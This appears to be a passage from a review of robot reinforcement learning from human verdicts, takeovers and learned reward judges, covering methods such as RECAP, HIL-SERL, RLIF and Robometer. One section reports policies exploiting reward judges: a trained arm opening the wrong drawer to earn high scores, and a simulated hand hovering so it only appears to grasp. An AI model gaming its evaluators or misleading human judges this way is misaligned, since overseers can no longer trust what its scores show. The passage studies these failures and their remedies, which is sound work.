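With these methods, the robot learned from 15 minutes to five hours of data per task, on top of one to ten hours of demonstrations. Success at driving in the screw rose from 20% to 65%. The robot also did the hardest part of the tasks up to three times as fast. For the Ethernet cable, half of its attempts were faster than every human demonstration. The median attempt took 66 commands, compared with 146 for people and 228 for the original model. If the plug didn't go in at once, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which nobody had demonstrated.

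Xu and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time on the Ethernet task. Removing the pull towards the proposal hurt performance most, which supports the advice to stay near known behaviour. Replacing the RL token with features from an ordinary image network halved throughput. A version that chose one command at a time couldn't reliably match the original model. That version also lacked the token, because the large model can't run 50 times a second, so the full method's shorter chain of decisions doesn't explain the whole difference.

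Two existing methods that choose one command at a time, including HIL-SERL, also failed on this task. Xu and colleagues note that HIL-SERL normally runs at 10 commands a second instead of 50 and inside a box that limits where the arm can go. Its failure here shows only that it doesn't transfer easily to this set-up.

### Sharing experience across 96 robots

A laboratory can also get more data by having many robots practise at once and using their attempts to train one shared policy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes an experiment with up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots. Demonstrations and human corrections first raised the average success rate on five tasks from 36% to 81%. After that, people only gave verdicts, reset the scenes and watched for danger.

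The method needs no value function. It uses successes and failures for different purposes:

1. Successful attempts from all the robots go into a shared buffer.
2. From each failed attempt, the program takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends a third of a second before the attempt stopped.
3. It searches the successful attempts for the ten passages that most resemble this clip in their images and joint positions, even if the robot moved more slowly there.
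4. The policy imitates the actions in and around those passages more often.

If one robot fails while fitting a charger into its slot, the shared policy gets extra training on how other robots fitted it. The policy never imitates the failed actions. Each short run of actions in the buffer has a priority, which determines how often the policy trains on it. After every useful search, the priority changes as follows:

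new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the run that lies inside a retrieved passage

Suppose two runs start with a priority of 1. If three failures in a row retrieve the first run but not the second, their priorities become 3.34 and 0.68, so the policy trains on the first about five times as often.

The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts on two robots that had supplied no training data.

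| Task | Robots in training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

The 96 robots made 9,834 attempts at packing a phone box in one working day. On average, a fault stopped at least one robot every 22 minutes, but the others kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. Off-policy training allows this because the robots don't have to finish together or run the same version of the policy. According to a replay of the day's records, waiting for every robot to finish an attempt before each update would have cut the number of attempts by two thirds.

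More robots generally gave better results. For the phone box, success was 86.7% with 16 robots and 98.3% with 96. Each robot practised for the same time, so the larger fleet also collected about six times as much data. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more robots rather than more attempts. With eight robots, success at the stool and the phone box fell below the starting level. The researchers suggest that small fleets collect too few successes to match the variety of failures.

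In another test with 16 robots, the policy imitated all successful attempts equally often. This is the most obvious way to use a verdict, but it lowered success at packing the phone box from 79.2% to 64.2%. The search for relevant passages prevented this drop, but the method is sensitive to its settings. For example, changing the 0.88 in the priority formula to 0.8 lowered success from 86.7% to 70.8%.

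*Learning from Fleet Experience* also reports success rates 11.5 and 12.3 percentage points higher, on average, than its own versions of RECAP and the RL-token method. These comparisons are much weaker evidence than the improvement over the starting policy, because the RL-token version practised on one robot and RECAP got one round of training. Amin and colleagues needed two rounds before throughput on their box task improved.

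The fleet reduces the number of corrections people have to make, but every attempt still needs a verdict and a reset. Outside the lunch break, the 96 robots averaged 24 attempts a minute, so people had to give 24 verdicts and empty 24 phone boxes every minute. If each person looked after four robots, as in *Zetta-RSR*, the fleet would need 24 people.

### Does one label contain enough information?

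A person who marks a fold as a success doesn't record whether the robot yanked the cloth. RECAP's reward also favours speed, so if yanking saves time and the shirt still looks neat, training will encourage it. A simulated walking robot in experiments by Lee and colleagues showed this kind of fault. It earned the maximum score from a hand-written reward by walking on one leg, but learned to use both legs with 200 human comparisons.

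The label can be simple because the recordings hold the detail. The value function can learn from hundreds of attempts which grips tend to come before failures, and the number of steps shows how fast each attempt was. People can also make the definition of success stricter, as in the collar test. But a strict definition helps only if the robot sometimes meets it, and the robot rarely did in the bread-and-can task that Torne and colleagues simulated.

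A laboratory can also collect more than one label per attempt. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose robot model from Physical Intelligence that was trained on demonstrations, failures and earlier models' attempts, including those from RECAP training. People scored the quality of attempts from 1 to 5 and marked the parts in which the robot made a mistake. The computer added each attempt's length, and all this information became part of the model's written input, much as the advantage label does in RECAP. When the robot is put to work, the input specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed that only the fastest 15% of recorded attempts reached.

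Without extra training for any one task, this model performed about as well as the separate RECAP-trained models for espresso, laundry and boxes, and had higher throughput at assembling boxes and folding varied laundry. It had learned partly from those models' recordings, so the labels let a single model learn from practice that specialised models had already done, but didn't replace that practice.

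When Ai and colleagues trained a version without the quality scores, mistake labels and speeds, it did worse on all of these tasks, especially in throughput. Leaving out the robots' own attempts also reduced performance. Mixed recordings are therefore more useful when the training data includes how good each one was. But the researchers removed the scores, labels and speeds together. Speed can be measured without human work, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the labels that people had to provide.

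## What can a robot learn from the moments when a person takes over?

Suppose the laundry robot is dragging a shirt towards the edge of the table. A person takes the controls, pulls the shirt back to the middle and lets go. The robot can infer three things from this takeover: the situation was going wrong, its last movements were bad, and the person's movements were better. Any of these can be false while the others are true. Someone may step in at the right moment and then handle the cloth clumsily, or show a good movement long after the real mistake. RECAP relies on the third inference and labels all the person's movements as good. Other methods rely on different ones, and the choice affects whether the robot can become better than the person who corrects it.

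### Copying the correction

The DAgger algorithm prepares an imitating policy for situations missing from the demonstrations. It lets the partly trained policy act and records what an expert would do in the situations the policy reaches. In one version, control switches between the policy and the expert at random. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes people worse teachers because the machine responds to their commands only part of the time. This feels like a lag in the controls, and they may start to overcorrect.

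HG-DAgger gives the person full control from the moment they take over until they hand it back. The computer records their actions only during that time, adds them to the original demonstrations and trains the policy to imitate the combined data. The method therefore treats the person's movements as better than the robot's, but it discards the robot's movements, so the policy never learns which of them led the person to take over.

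Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a car that had to weave between parked cars, in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. Training started from 10,000 demonstrated actions, and each of five rounds of corrections added at most 2,000 more. In simulation, the policy learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain imitation, measured by how often the car crashed or left the road.

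HG-DAgger also used the timing of the takeovers to set a threshold for when the policy was too unsure to be trusted. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the program recorded how much they disagreed each time the driver stepped in. The threshold was the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. The method depends on an alert driver, and Kelly and colleagues warn that it does not suit tasks where people can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

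### Treating the takeover as a penalty

Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, although it should learn to avoid getting so close to a collision.

RLIF therefore treats a takeover as a sign that the robot's action was bad. It gives the step just before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, with no reward for completing the task. A Q-function carries the penalty backwards, just as it does with a final reward, so the policy also learns to avoid the earlier actions that lead to a takeover. The person's corrections also go into the replay buffer, but the policy doesn't have to copy them.

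Luo, Dong and colleagues tested this with simulated experts of varying skill. An expert took over 95% of the time when a separate value function rated the expert's action clearly above the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. In one task, a robot hand had to turn a pen to a given position. With an expert that reached only about 10% of the reference score, RLIF scored 64 and HG-DAgger scored 29. RLIF's score fell to 28 when the takeovers came at random moments, so their timing carried information.

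These experts judged much better than they acted, which favours RLIF. When the researchers made the experts' judgement worse, the trained policies got worse too. The paper's theory also depends on the difference between how well experts judge and how well they act. Suppose the best possible policy scores 100, the expert's own actions score 60, and the policy behind the expert's judgement scores 90. The proof shows that DAgger falls short of the best policy by at most 40 points and RLIF by at most 10, plus an error term in each case. These are worst-case limits, so they don't prove that RLIF will do better on a given task.

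The researchers also tested the method with a real arm and a human operator. After 20 minutes of training, including resets and computation, the arm could fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres every time. It also learned to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open with 95% success. The operator has to take over when the robot is doing nothing, as well as when there is danger. Because finishing the task earns no reward, a robot that stands still without being interrupted gets 0, the highest possible score.

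### Learning from a push on the arm

People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm. Many robots treat a push as a disturbance: they yield like a spring and return to the planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, extend work from 2017 in which a push counts as evidence about what the person wants. They assume that the person has this reward in mind:

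reward = θ · φ − λ × (human force)²

Here φ is a list of features, such as the height and tilt of a coffee mug the robot is carrying, and θ is the weight of each. The last term means that people would rather not push. If someone pushes anyway, the robot's current weights are probably wrong, so the program shifts them to favour the features of the pushed path. After someone pushes the mug closer to the table, the robot carries it low for the rest of the trip and will do the same over a second table. HG-DAgger would have recorded only how to lower the arm at that point.

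People find it hard to push a seven-joint arm precisely. A push that lowers the mug may also tilt it, and the robot would then wrongly learn that the person wants the mug tilted. Losey and colleagues reduce this problem by updating only the feature that best matches the push. In their user studies, people taught the robot mid-task and preferred it to one that didn't learn.

This method works only if engineers have listed the right features in advance. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the list with a neural network that learns from all three kinds of input. When a person demonstrates or corrects a movement, a program generates slightly altered versions of it, and the network learns to score the person's version higher. When a person ranks movements, the network learns from those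 comparisons directly. An optimiser then finds a path with a high score, so the robot doesn't need trial and error while someone is within reach. Their method assumes that the person's path is better than every nearby alternative, which is doubtful when someone pushes the robot in a hurry.

### How HIL-SERL uses corrections

HIL-SERL is the system that later work on takeovers is usually compared with. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy for each task as follows:

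1. An operator moves the robot by remote control to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images, usually with over 95% accuracy.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration buffer.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or is heading for trouble. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer, and the corrections go into both.
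4. A Q-function and a policy train on batches drawn half from each buffer. The only reward for completing the task comes from the classifier.

The equal split keeps human data influential. If the demonstration buffer holds 3,000 steps and the other holds 27,000, training uses each step in the smaller buffer nine times as often. But the policy gets no reward for imitating the human. If the robot finds a quicker route to success than a person's correction, the Q-function will give that route a higher value. HIL-SERL thus assumes none of the three messages in advance and uses the task reward to learn how good each action was.

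Luo, Xu and colleagues trained 12 policies. All of them succeeded in every one of 100 test attempts, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation. The successful attempts took 5.4 seconds on average instead of 9.6, which is 1.8 times as fast. These are some of the individual results:

| Task | Training (hours) | Success with imitation | Time with imitation (seconds) | Time with HIL-SERL (seconds) |
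|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clipping a USB cable in place | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Handing an object to the other arm | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. For ten of the tasks, the imitation method was HG-DAgger, which had as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. For flipping an object and whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, where takeovers are impractical, it was plain imitation of 200 and 50 demonstrations respectively. In each case, HIL-SERL also had information from the success classifier, which HG-DAgger does not use.

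The intervention rate, the share of steps under human control, fell to zero during training. Takeovers were long at first and became brief. With HG-DAgger, the rate did not fall consistently. The researchers recommend that people make specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore by itself.

To test whether the corrections were necessary, the researchers replaced them with more demonstrations, 200 instead of the usual 20. Success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for the flipping task. Corrections therefore matter most when the robot has to react to what it feels and sees during the task. A flip is closer to a single practised motion, and the Jenga policy also learned without live corrections.

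### How HIL-SERL did on other tasks

Three groups later compared HIL-SERL with their own methods, in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (which introduces PACT), *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *OHP-RL*. The table gives success rates without human help.

| New method | Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | New method's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
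| PACT | Pressing a toaster handle | not tested | 85% | 95% |
| PACT | Inserting a block | not tested | 73% | 90% |
| PACT | Picking up a banana | not tested | 67% | 95% |
| PACT | Moving an eggplant to a plate | not tested | 55% | 70% |
| PACT | Moving a part between pegs | not tested | 10% | 62.5% |
| OHP-RL | Pressing a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% |
| OHP-RL | Pushing a ball | 26% | 36% | 70% |
| OHP-RL | Moving a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 68% |
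| ReF-HIL | Pushing a T-shaped block | 86.7% | 16.7% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Unscrewing a cap | 76.7% | 1.7% | 100% |
| ReF-HIL | Fitting a gear | 38.3% | 6.7% | 95% |
| ReF-HIL | Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 91.7% |
| ReF-HIL | Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 95% |

HIL-SERL averages 36% over these 13 tasks. Its perfect results clearly don't carry over automatically to another laboratory, but the table is weaker evidence about which method is best, because each group was comparing HIL-SERL with its own method, which it knew how to tune. The groups' own methods were also designed to learn fast. ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of practice, whereas the original HIL-SERL policies had at least an hour, and in one case six hours.

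HG-DAgger's results are another reason for caution. It did worse than HIL-SERL on all three OHP-RL tasks and better on all five ReF-HIL tasks, although Luo, Wang and colleagues used the public code for both methods and gave them the same 20 demonstrations. Whether it is better to copy corrections or score them with a reward seems to depend heavily on the task and set-up.

The PACT study has the most detailed figures on human effort. The operator controlled the robot for 47.1% of the steps with HIL-SERL and 32.3% with PACT, and average training time fell from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. If those shares hold for the whole running time, the operator steered for about 40 minutes per task with HIL-SERL and 24 with PACT. On the hardest task, moving a part between pegs, the operator still controlled the robot for 47.2% of the steps with PACT. With ReF-HIL, takeovers in the plug task stopped after the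 policy reached 90% success at about 41 minutes.

### When a rescue makes a mistake look good

All three new methods try to learn more from the decision to take over, which HIL-SERL doesn't use directly. PACT and ReF-HIL also address a side effect of rescues, which can make the robot overvalue the mistakes that led to them. Suppose the robot drags a plug off course, a person takes over ten steps later, and the plug is in the socket 20 steps after that. With a discount factor of 0.98, the success is worth 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55, at the moment of the mistake. The Q-function is meant to estimate what the robot would achieve alone from that point. Early in training, however, its estimates for the later steps come largely from the person's success, so the mistake can get a high value even though the robot would have failed. Luo, Xu and colleagues had already warned that long takeovers that repeatedly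 end in success inflate the estimates and make training unstable.

PACT first looks for the bad stretch before the takeover. A small model trained on the demonstrations estimates how far the task has progressed, and a drop in its estimate marks the start of the stretch. The program then checks whether the Q-function contradicts the person's judgement at the moment of the takeover, and lowers the training targets in the bad stretch if it does:

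new target = old target − w × max(Q(robot's action) − Q(person's action), 0)

The weight w rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end, because the early actions may have been harmless. If the Q-function assigns 0.7 to the robot's action and 0.5 to the person's, the first target in the stretch drops by 0.01 and the last by 0.2. PACT also pulls the policy directly towards the person's action and away from the one that caused the takeover. On the block task, success after 30 minutes was 90% with both parts, 80% without the direct pull and 60% without the lowered targets.

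In the bad stretches, HIL-SERL overestimated the returns the robot actually collected by 0.02 to 0.11, while PACT underestimated them by 0.04 to 0.15. PACT's estimates were further from the recorded return on four of the five tasks. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because the recorded returns include the person's rescue and PACT's correction is partly meant to lower the estimates. PACT describes the correction as a push in the right direction rather than an exact value.

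ReF-HIL sets a lower limit on its value estimates for human-like actions. The limit comes from a separate value function that learns mainly from successful human recordings, and training penalises the main Q-function whenever it rates those actions below the limit. The robot's last ten steps before a takeover must rank below the human-like action. If the person marks a situation as beyond saving, the program assigns it the value of a failure. Without this guidance, success at routing two cables fell from 95% to 46.7%. The cable task has two stages and gives a reward only at the end, so the program would otherwise give the early steps little or no value for a long time.

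### Corrections that come late, vary or are slow

By the time someone takes over, the mistake has already happened. RLIF penalises a single step and relies on learning the Q-function to carry the penalty back to the steps that caused the problem. ReF-HIL penalises the last ten steps, or one second at ten commands a second. That covers an ordinary reaction time, but it misses a bad grip that causes trouble 20 seconds later, and it can penalise good steps if the operator reacts fast. PACT does not fix how many steps before the takeover count as part of the mistake, but its progress model can be wrong on tasks that repeat a movement or have to go backwards before they go forwards.

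Corrections also vary in quality, and OHP-RL is designed for this. It stores the person's action together with the robot's rejected one and treats them as a preference. A learned number β between 0 and 1, called a gate, sets how strongly the policy moves towards the first action and away from the second. In situations where someone took over, training moves β towards

sigmoid(Q(person's action) − Q(current policy's action))

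Elsewhere, training moves it towards zero. If the person's action has a value of 0.8 and the policy's has 0.3, the target is 0.62. If the policy later finds a better action and the values are reversed, the target is 0.38. With a single reward of 1 for success, the target will mostly stay between 0.27 and 0.73, so OHP-RL adjusts how much the correction counts but rarely ignores it.

On the bell task, a constant β of 0.5 gave 76% success, compared with 100% for the learned gate. A gate trained towards 0.5 wherever people had taken over also reached 100%, though the robot was slower, so most of the benefit didn't come from comparing the two values. A takeover can also add information that a success label lacks. The robot was supposed to press the bell from above, but without the preferences it tended to rush in and slide sideways near the button.

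To test how the methods handle poor corrections, the researchers had the operator in the sandbag task only move the arm away from danger, without bringing it closer to the goal. OHP-RL's success rate fell from 68% to 52%. The success rate of SiLRI, which relies more on imitating corrections, fell from 66% to 30%.

To handle imperfect corrections, ReF-HIL puts a "fence" around the actions that people took in similar situations. The policy can choose the highest-value action inside the fence, and training pulls it back if it goes outside. When Luo, Wang and colleagues added a penalty for differing from the human-like action inside the fence, the cable policy reached 45% success after 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. They ran each version only once. The gear policy did better without the fence, succeeding in 100% of attempts instead of 95% and needing about half as many steps.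 The researchers suggest that inconsistent corrections may have put the fence in the wrong place.

Speed is difficult to teach by taking over, because an operator who sees that the robot is slow usually can't move it faster with a 3D mouse. In tests by Luo, Xu and colleagues, HIL-SERL's policies got faster as corrections accumulated, while HG-DAgger's did not. HIL-SERL's policies sped up because discounting makes an early success worth more. With a discount factor of 0.98 and ten commands a second, a success after 5.4 seconds is worth 0.34 and one after 9.6 seconds is worth 0.14. ReF-HIL applies a small penalty for every step, and one of its cable attempts took 57 steps, compared with 61 for the fastest demonstration. In both methods, the robot learned to move faster from the task reward, and the takeovers only helped it succeed often enough to learn from that reward.

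### Practising only the steps that fail

A robot that does most of a task well wastes an operator's time if it has to repeat the whole task to practise one step. If five steps each succeed 95% of the time and a sixth succeeds half the time, the whole task succeeds 39% of the time. Raising the sixth step's success rate to 90% raises the whole task's to 70%.

*From Pretraining to Proficiency* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PARTS, a method in which the robot practises only such weak steps, without corrective takeovers. As in the RL-token method by Xu and colleagues, a small network adjusts the commands of a vision-language-action model that stays unchanged. People watch the robot fail, choose the steps to practise, and describe when each step starts, what counts as success and which parts of the movement may change. AI coding agents turn these descriptions into programs that start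 the practice, check the result and, where possible, reset the scene.

When sorting LEGO bricks, the network could change only how far the gripper opened. This still raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82% after 17 minutes of practice, because each attempt repeats the same grasp ten times. Success at moving a cable from one router to another rose from 50% to 95% after 29 minutes. The paper also reports an increase from 32% to 61% for its two-armed robot, but these figures average the LEGO score with the success rate for putting two earbuds in their case. They imply that success on the earbud task rose from about 10% to about 40%.

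Su and colleagues gave the other methods the same amount of robot time. On the cable task, their own version of the RL-token method, again without takeovers, succeeded in 70% of attempts, and a method that retrained the large model on the whole task succeeded in 20%. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gap between 95% and 70% is only five attempts. They didn't test HIL-SERL.

With PARTS, people do much of their work before practice begins. Someone still has to identify the weak steps, record a few demonstrations of them and check the programs' decisions. In the earbud task, a person also checked the success labels, because the program couldn't reliably distinguish a seated earbud from one resting on the case. The person also had to pull seated earbuds out because the robot couldn't. The method needs a starting policy that sometimes gets the weak step right. In these tasks, the starting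 policy succeeded more than a quarter of the time before any practice. A robot that never succeeds would still need someone to demonstrate the step.

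## Can a learned judge or a simulator stand in for the person?

PARTS can check its own results on some tasks, but a person still had to check the labels for the earbuds. A model that scored every attempt reliably would save people that work, and a simulator would save them the resets as well. Both already work on some tasks, but a model can give a bad attempt a high score, and a simulated shirt doesn't move quite like a real one.

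### Success classifiers and progress scores

A success classifier like the one in HIL-SERL is the simplest kind of learned judge. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robots, turns the classifier's output into a reward:

reward = log p(success)

An image with a success probability of 0.9 earns about −0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 earns −4.6.

A policy that maximises this reward can reach situations unlike any of the training images, where the classifier may wrongly give a high score. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that preventing this in advance would take failure images from every situation the robot could reach. One remedy in SERL is to add every situation the policy visits to the classifier's failure examples and retrain it after each round. The 2019 paper proposes asking a person to label a modest number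 of images from the robot's practice.

A classifier also needs new images for each task and usually gives no credit until the task is nearly finished. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, present VLAC, which compares two images from the same attempt. It outputs how much closer the second is to the goal, or a negative number if the robot has undone some of its work. The training labels come from the clock:

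progress = time between the images / time left after the first image

In a ten-second video of a success, the step from second 2 to second 6 covers four of the remaining eight seconds, so it counts as 50% of the remaining work. Nobody has to annotate the videos, so Zhai and colleagues could use over 3,000 hours of video of people and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. The formula assumes that people make steady progress. To allow for pauses, the program sets the progress to zero when the two images are almost identical. It also gives some image pairs the wrong instruction and sets their progress to zero, which teaches the model to take the instruction into account.

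PPO then used VLAC's scores to train a policy on real arms. Across four tasks, which included unfolding a mat and scooping rice, success rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Each final success rate comes from only ten trials. The policy had first learned from nearly 100 demonstrations. Training could collapse if the robot went too long without a success. Extra demonstrations, or starting the robot in situations where it often failed, raised the average final success rate from 88% to between 93% and 98%.

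### Asking a general model

A general vision-language model can judge a robot without training on robot rewards. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, had Google's Gemini rate clips on a scale such as "very bad" to "very good", then trained a smaller reward model on the ratings. They preferred ratings to comparisons because a comparison requires two clips, and when both are equally bad, the vision-language model often reports a difference that isn't there.

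Luu and colleagues designed their method, ERL-VLM, to tolerate wrong ratings. The usual loss, −log P(rating), is 4.6 when the reward model assigns a wrong rating a probability of 0.01, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. They instead add up the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the given rating, 0 for the others). That sum can't exceed 2, so one wrong rating has less effect on training. They also include every rating level in each training batch, because nearly all clips are bad at the start.

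In *TOPReward*, Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) show a model the video so far, state that it shows a robot completing the task, and ask whether this is true, rather than asking for a rating. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model's next word is "True". If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 during a movement, the movement has probably helped. At the method's simplest setting, imitation learning would give this movement 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 times the normal weight. Weighting demonstrations this way improved success on six tasks with a real arm, in the best case from seven out of ten to ten out of ten.

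It is unclear how good these scores are. Chen and colleagues measured how well scores rise with time during successful attempts. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TOPReward got 0.94 and a trained reward model called Robometer got 0.86. In a similar test by Robometer's developers, TOPReward got 0.40 and Robometer got 0.94. The two groups used different videos and may have phrased the question differently, which matters because Chen and colleagues found that putting the question in a chat format can make the scores much worse. The measure is also weak, because anything that rises steadily with time, such as a stopwatch reading, would get a perfect 1 whatever the robot does.

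### Reward models trained on robot videos

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model to score whole attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). Public robot recordings contain mostly successes, so they created failures by keeping a video and changing its instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure when the instruction is "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut successful videos short. Together with real failures that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

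The test set contained 2,831 examples that a person had checked, with task descriptions that didn't appear in training. The larger RoboReward model, with eight billion parameters, was off by 0.67 points on average. The best general model of the 22 tested, GPT-5 mini, was off by 0.69, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.91. Training without the created failures raised the smaller RoboReward model's average error from 0.85 to 1.45. Accuracy also varied between robots, and the larger model was off by 1.39 points on recordings from one two-armed robot.

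Lee and colleagues then used different judges to train a real arm on two new tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The learned judge was clearly useful, but it saved little work. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 steps per attempt. If most attempts ran to the limit, the person gave fewer than about a hundred verdicts. Someone who has to reset the scene anyway could judge each attempt by pressing a button and get a better policy. A learned judge is more valuable when many robots practise at once or when the method needs a score during the attempt.

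*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that estimates the robot's progress and probability of success at each moment of an attempt. It was trained on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people. It also learned to predict which of two recordings better fits an instruction, using the same kind of loss as the Bradley-Terry model. A program creates these comparisons by pairing a success with a failure, swapping instructions or playing part of a video backwards. The model can therefore learn from failed attempts that have no progress scores.

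Liang and colleagues measured how well each model ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in 976 new recordings from three institutions. A score of 1 means every pair is in the right order, and 0 is no better than chance. Robometer scored 0.64, and the two RoboReward models scored 0.50 and 0.47. When Robometer was trained on RoboReward's smaller data set, it scored 0.55, so both the method and the extra data helped.

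On a real arm, 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's scores raised success at a simple task from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward's scores, success reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward didn't improve it. Each result comes from 20 attempts, and people still reset the scene by hand.

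### How a policy exploits a judge's blind spot

Sometimes testing the policy is enough to make it obvious that a judge has failed. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a nut-assembly task with a vision-language model as its only judge. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case that is easier to miss because the success rate improved. A simulated arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but it sometimes opened the upper one. Training it with Robometer's scores raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which it opened the wrong drawer and failed also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own measurement of the drawer, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin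 of error.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time.

Even if opening the wrong drawer scores lower than success, training can make it more common, because it only has to score better than the average attempt. The rule for a policy that has to stay close to its earlier behaviour applies here too, with scores in place of advantages. Training multiplies each outcome's share by e^(score / β) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. Suppose 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.6, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.55, and the remaining 69% fail without doing much and score 0.1. With β = 0.5, training raises successes to 31% and wrong-drawer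 failures to 23%, while the share of other failures shrinks.

Luo and colleagues also ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 attempts per row.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with redrawn images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

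The last row shows their repair. Before scoring an attempt, the program redraws the images with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place. A robot that has opened only the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. This is easy in a simulator, but real camera footage would need editing. A laboratory can more easily use their advance check, which is to score some attempts by the untrained policy and see whether any type of failure scores above the average. In a block-stacking task, this check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training in that arrangement raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

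People can also misjudge what a robot has done. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which a person watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged its attempts to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. A second camera would have exposed this. In the drawer task, by contrast, the model gave a high score even though the images showed the mistake.

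### Correcting the judge during practice

A policy keeps encountering new situations, so it makes sense to keep correcting the judge. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called ARHI, which starts with a reward model based on a vision-language model. The vision-language model stays fixed, and small updates during practice adapt its scores to the robot and the task. The updates come from occasional human interventions, which the system turns into training signals for both the reward model and the policy.

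In six real tasks, ARHI reduced human effort by 28.0% and the loss of performance under changed conditions by 47.6%. People still have to watch the robot and step in.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, try to automate the resets as well. In their system, FIND, a vision-language model runs the practice:

1. It looks at the table and works out which of eight tasks are possible.
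2. The program picks one of them at random, with a weight of 1 minus its recent success rate. A task that succeeds half the time is five times as likely to come up as one that succeeds 90% of the time.
3. The robot attempts the task.
4. The model compares images from before and after the attempt and labels it a success or a failure.
5. The robot learns from the label, and the table stays as it is for the next task.

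The tasks come in pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing a drawer or hanging a mug on a stand and taking it off. Completing one sets up the other, so nobody has to restore the scene. The robot learned small corrections to the output of a fixed vision-language-action model and applied a correction only when its Q-function predicted a clear benefit.

Over five runs, average success rose from 55% to 71.9%. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which agreed with people on all 100 image pairs in a separate test. It only had to answer simple yes-or-no questions about a tidy table, so the result doesn't contradict the larger errors that Lee and colleagues found. By the end of training, the judge's estimate of recent success was 70.4%, close to the 71.9% scored by people. If the policy had learned to exploit the judge, the judge's estimate would probably have been much higher.

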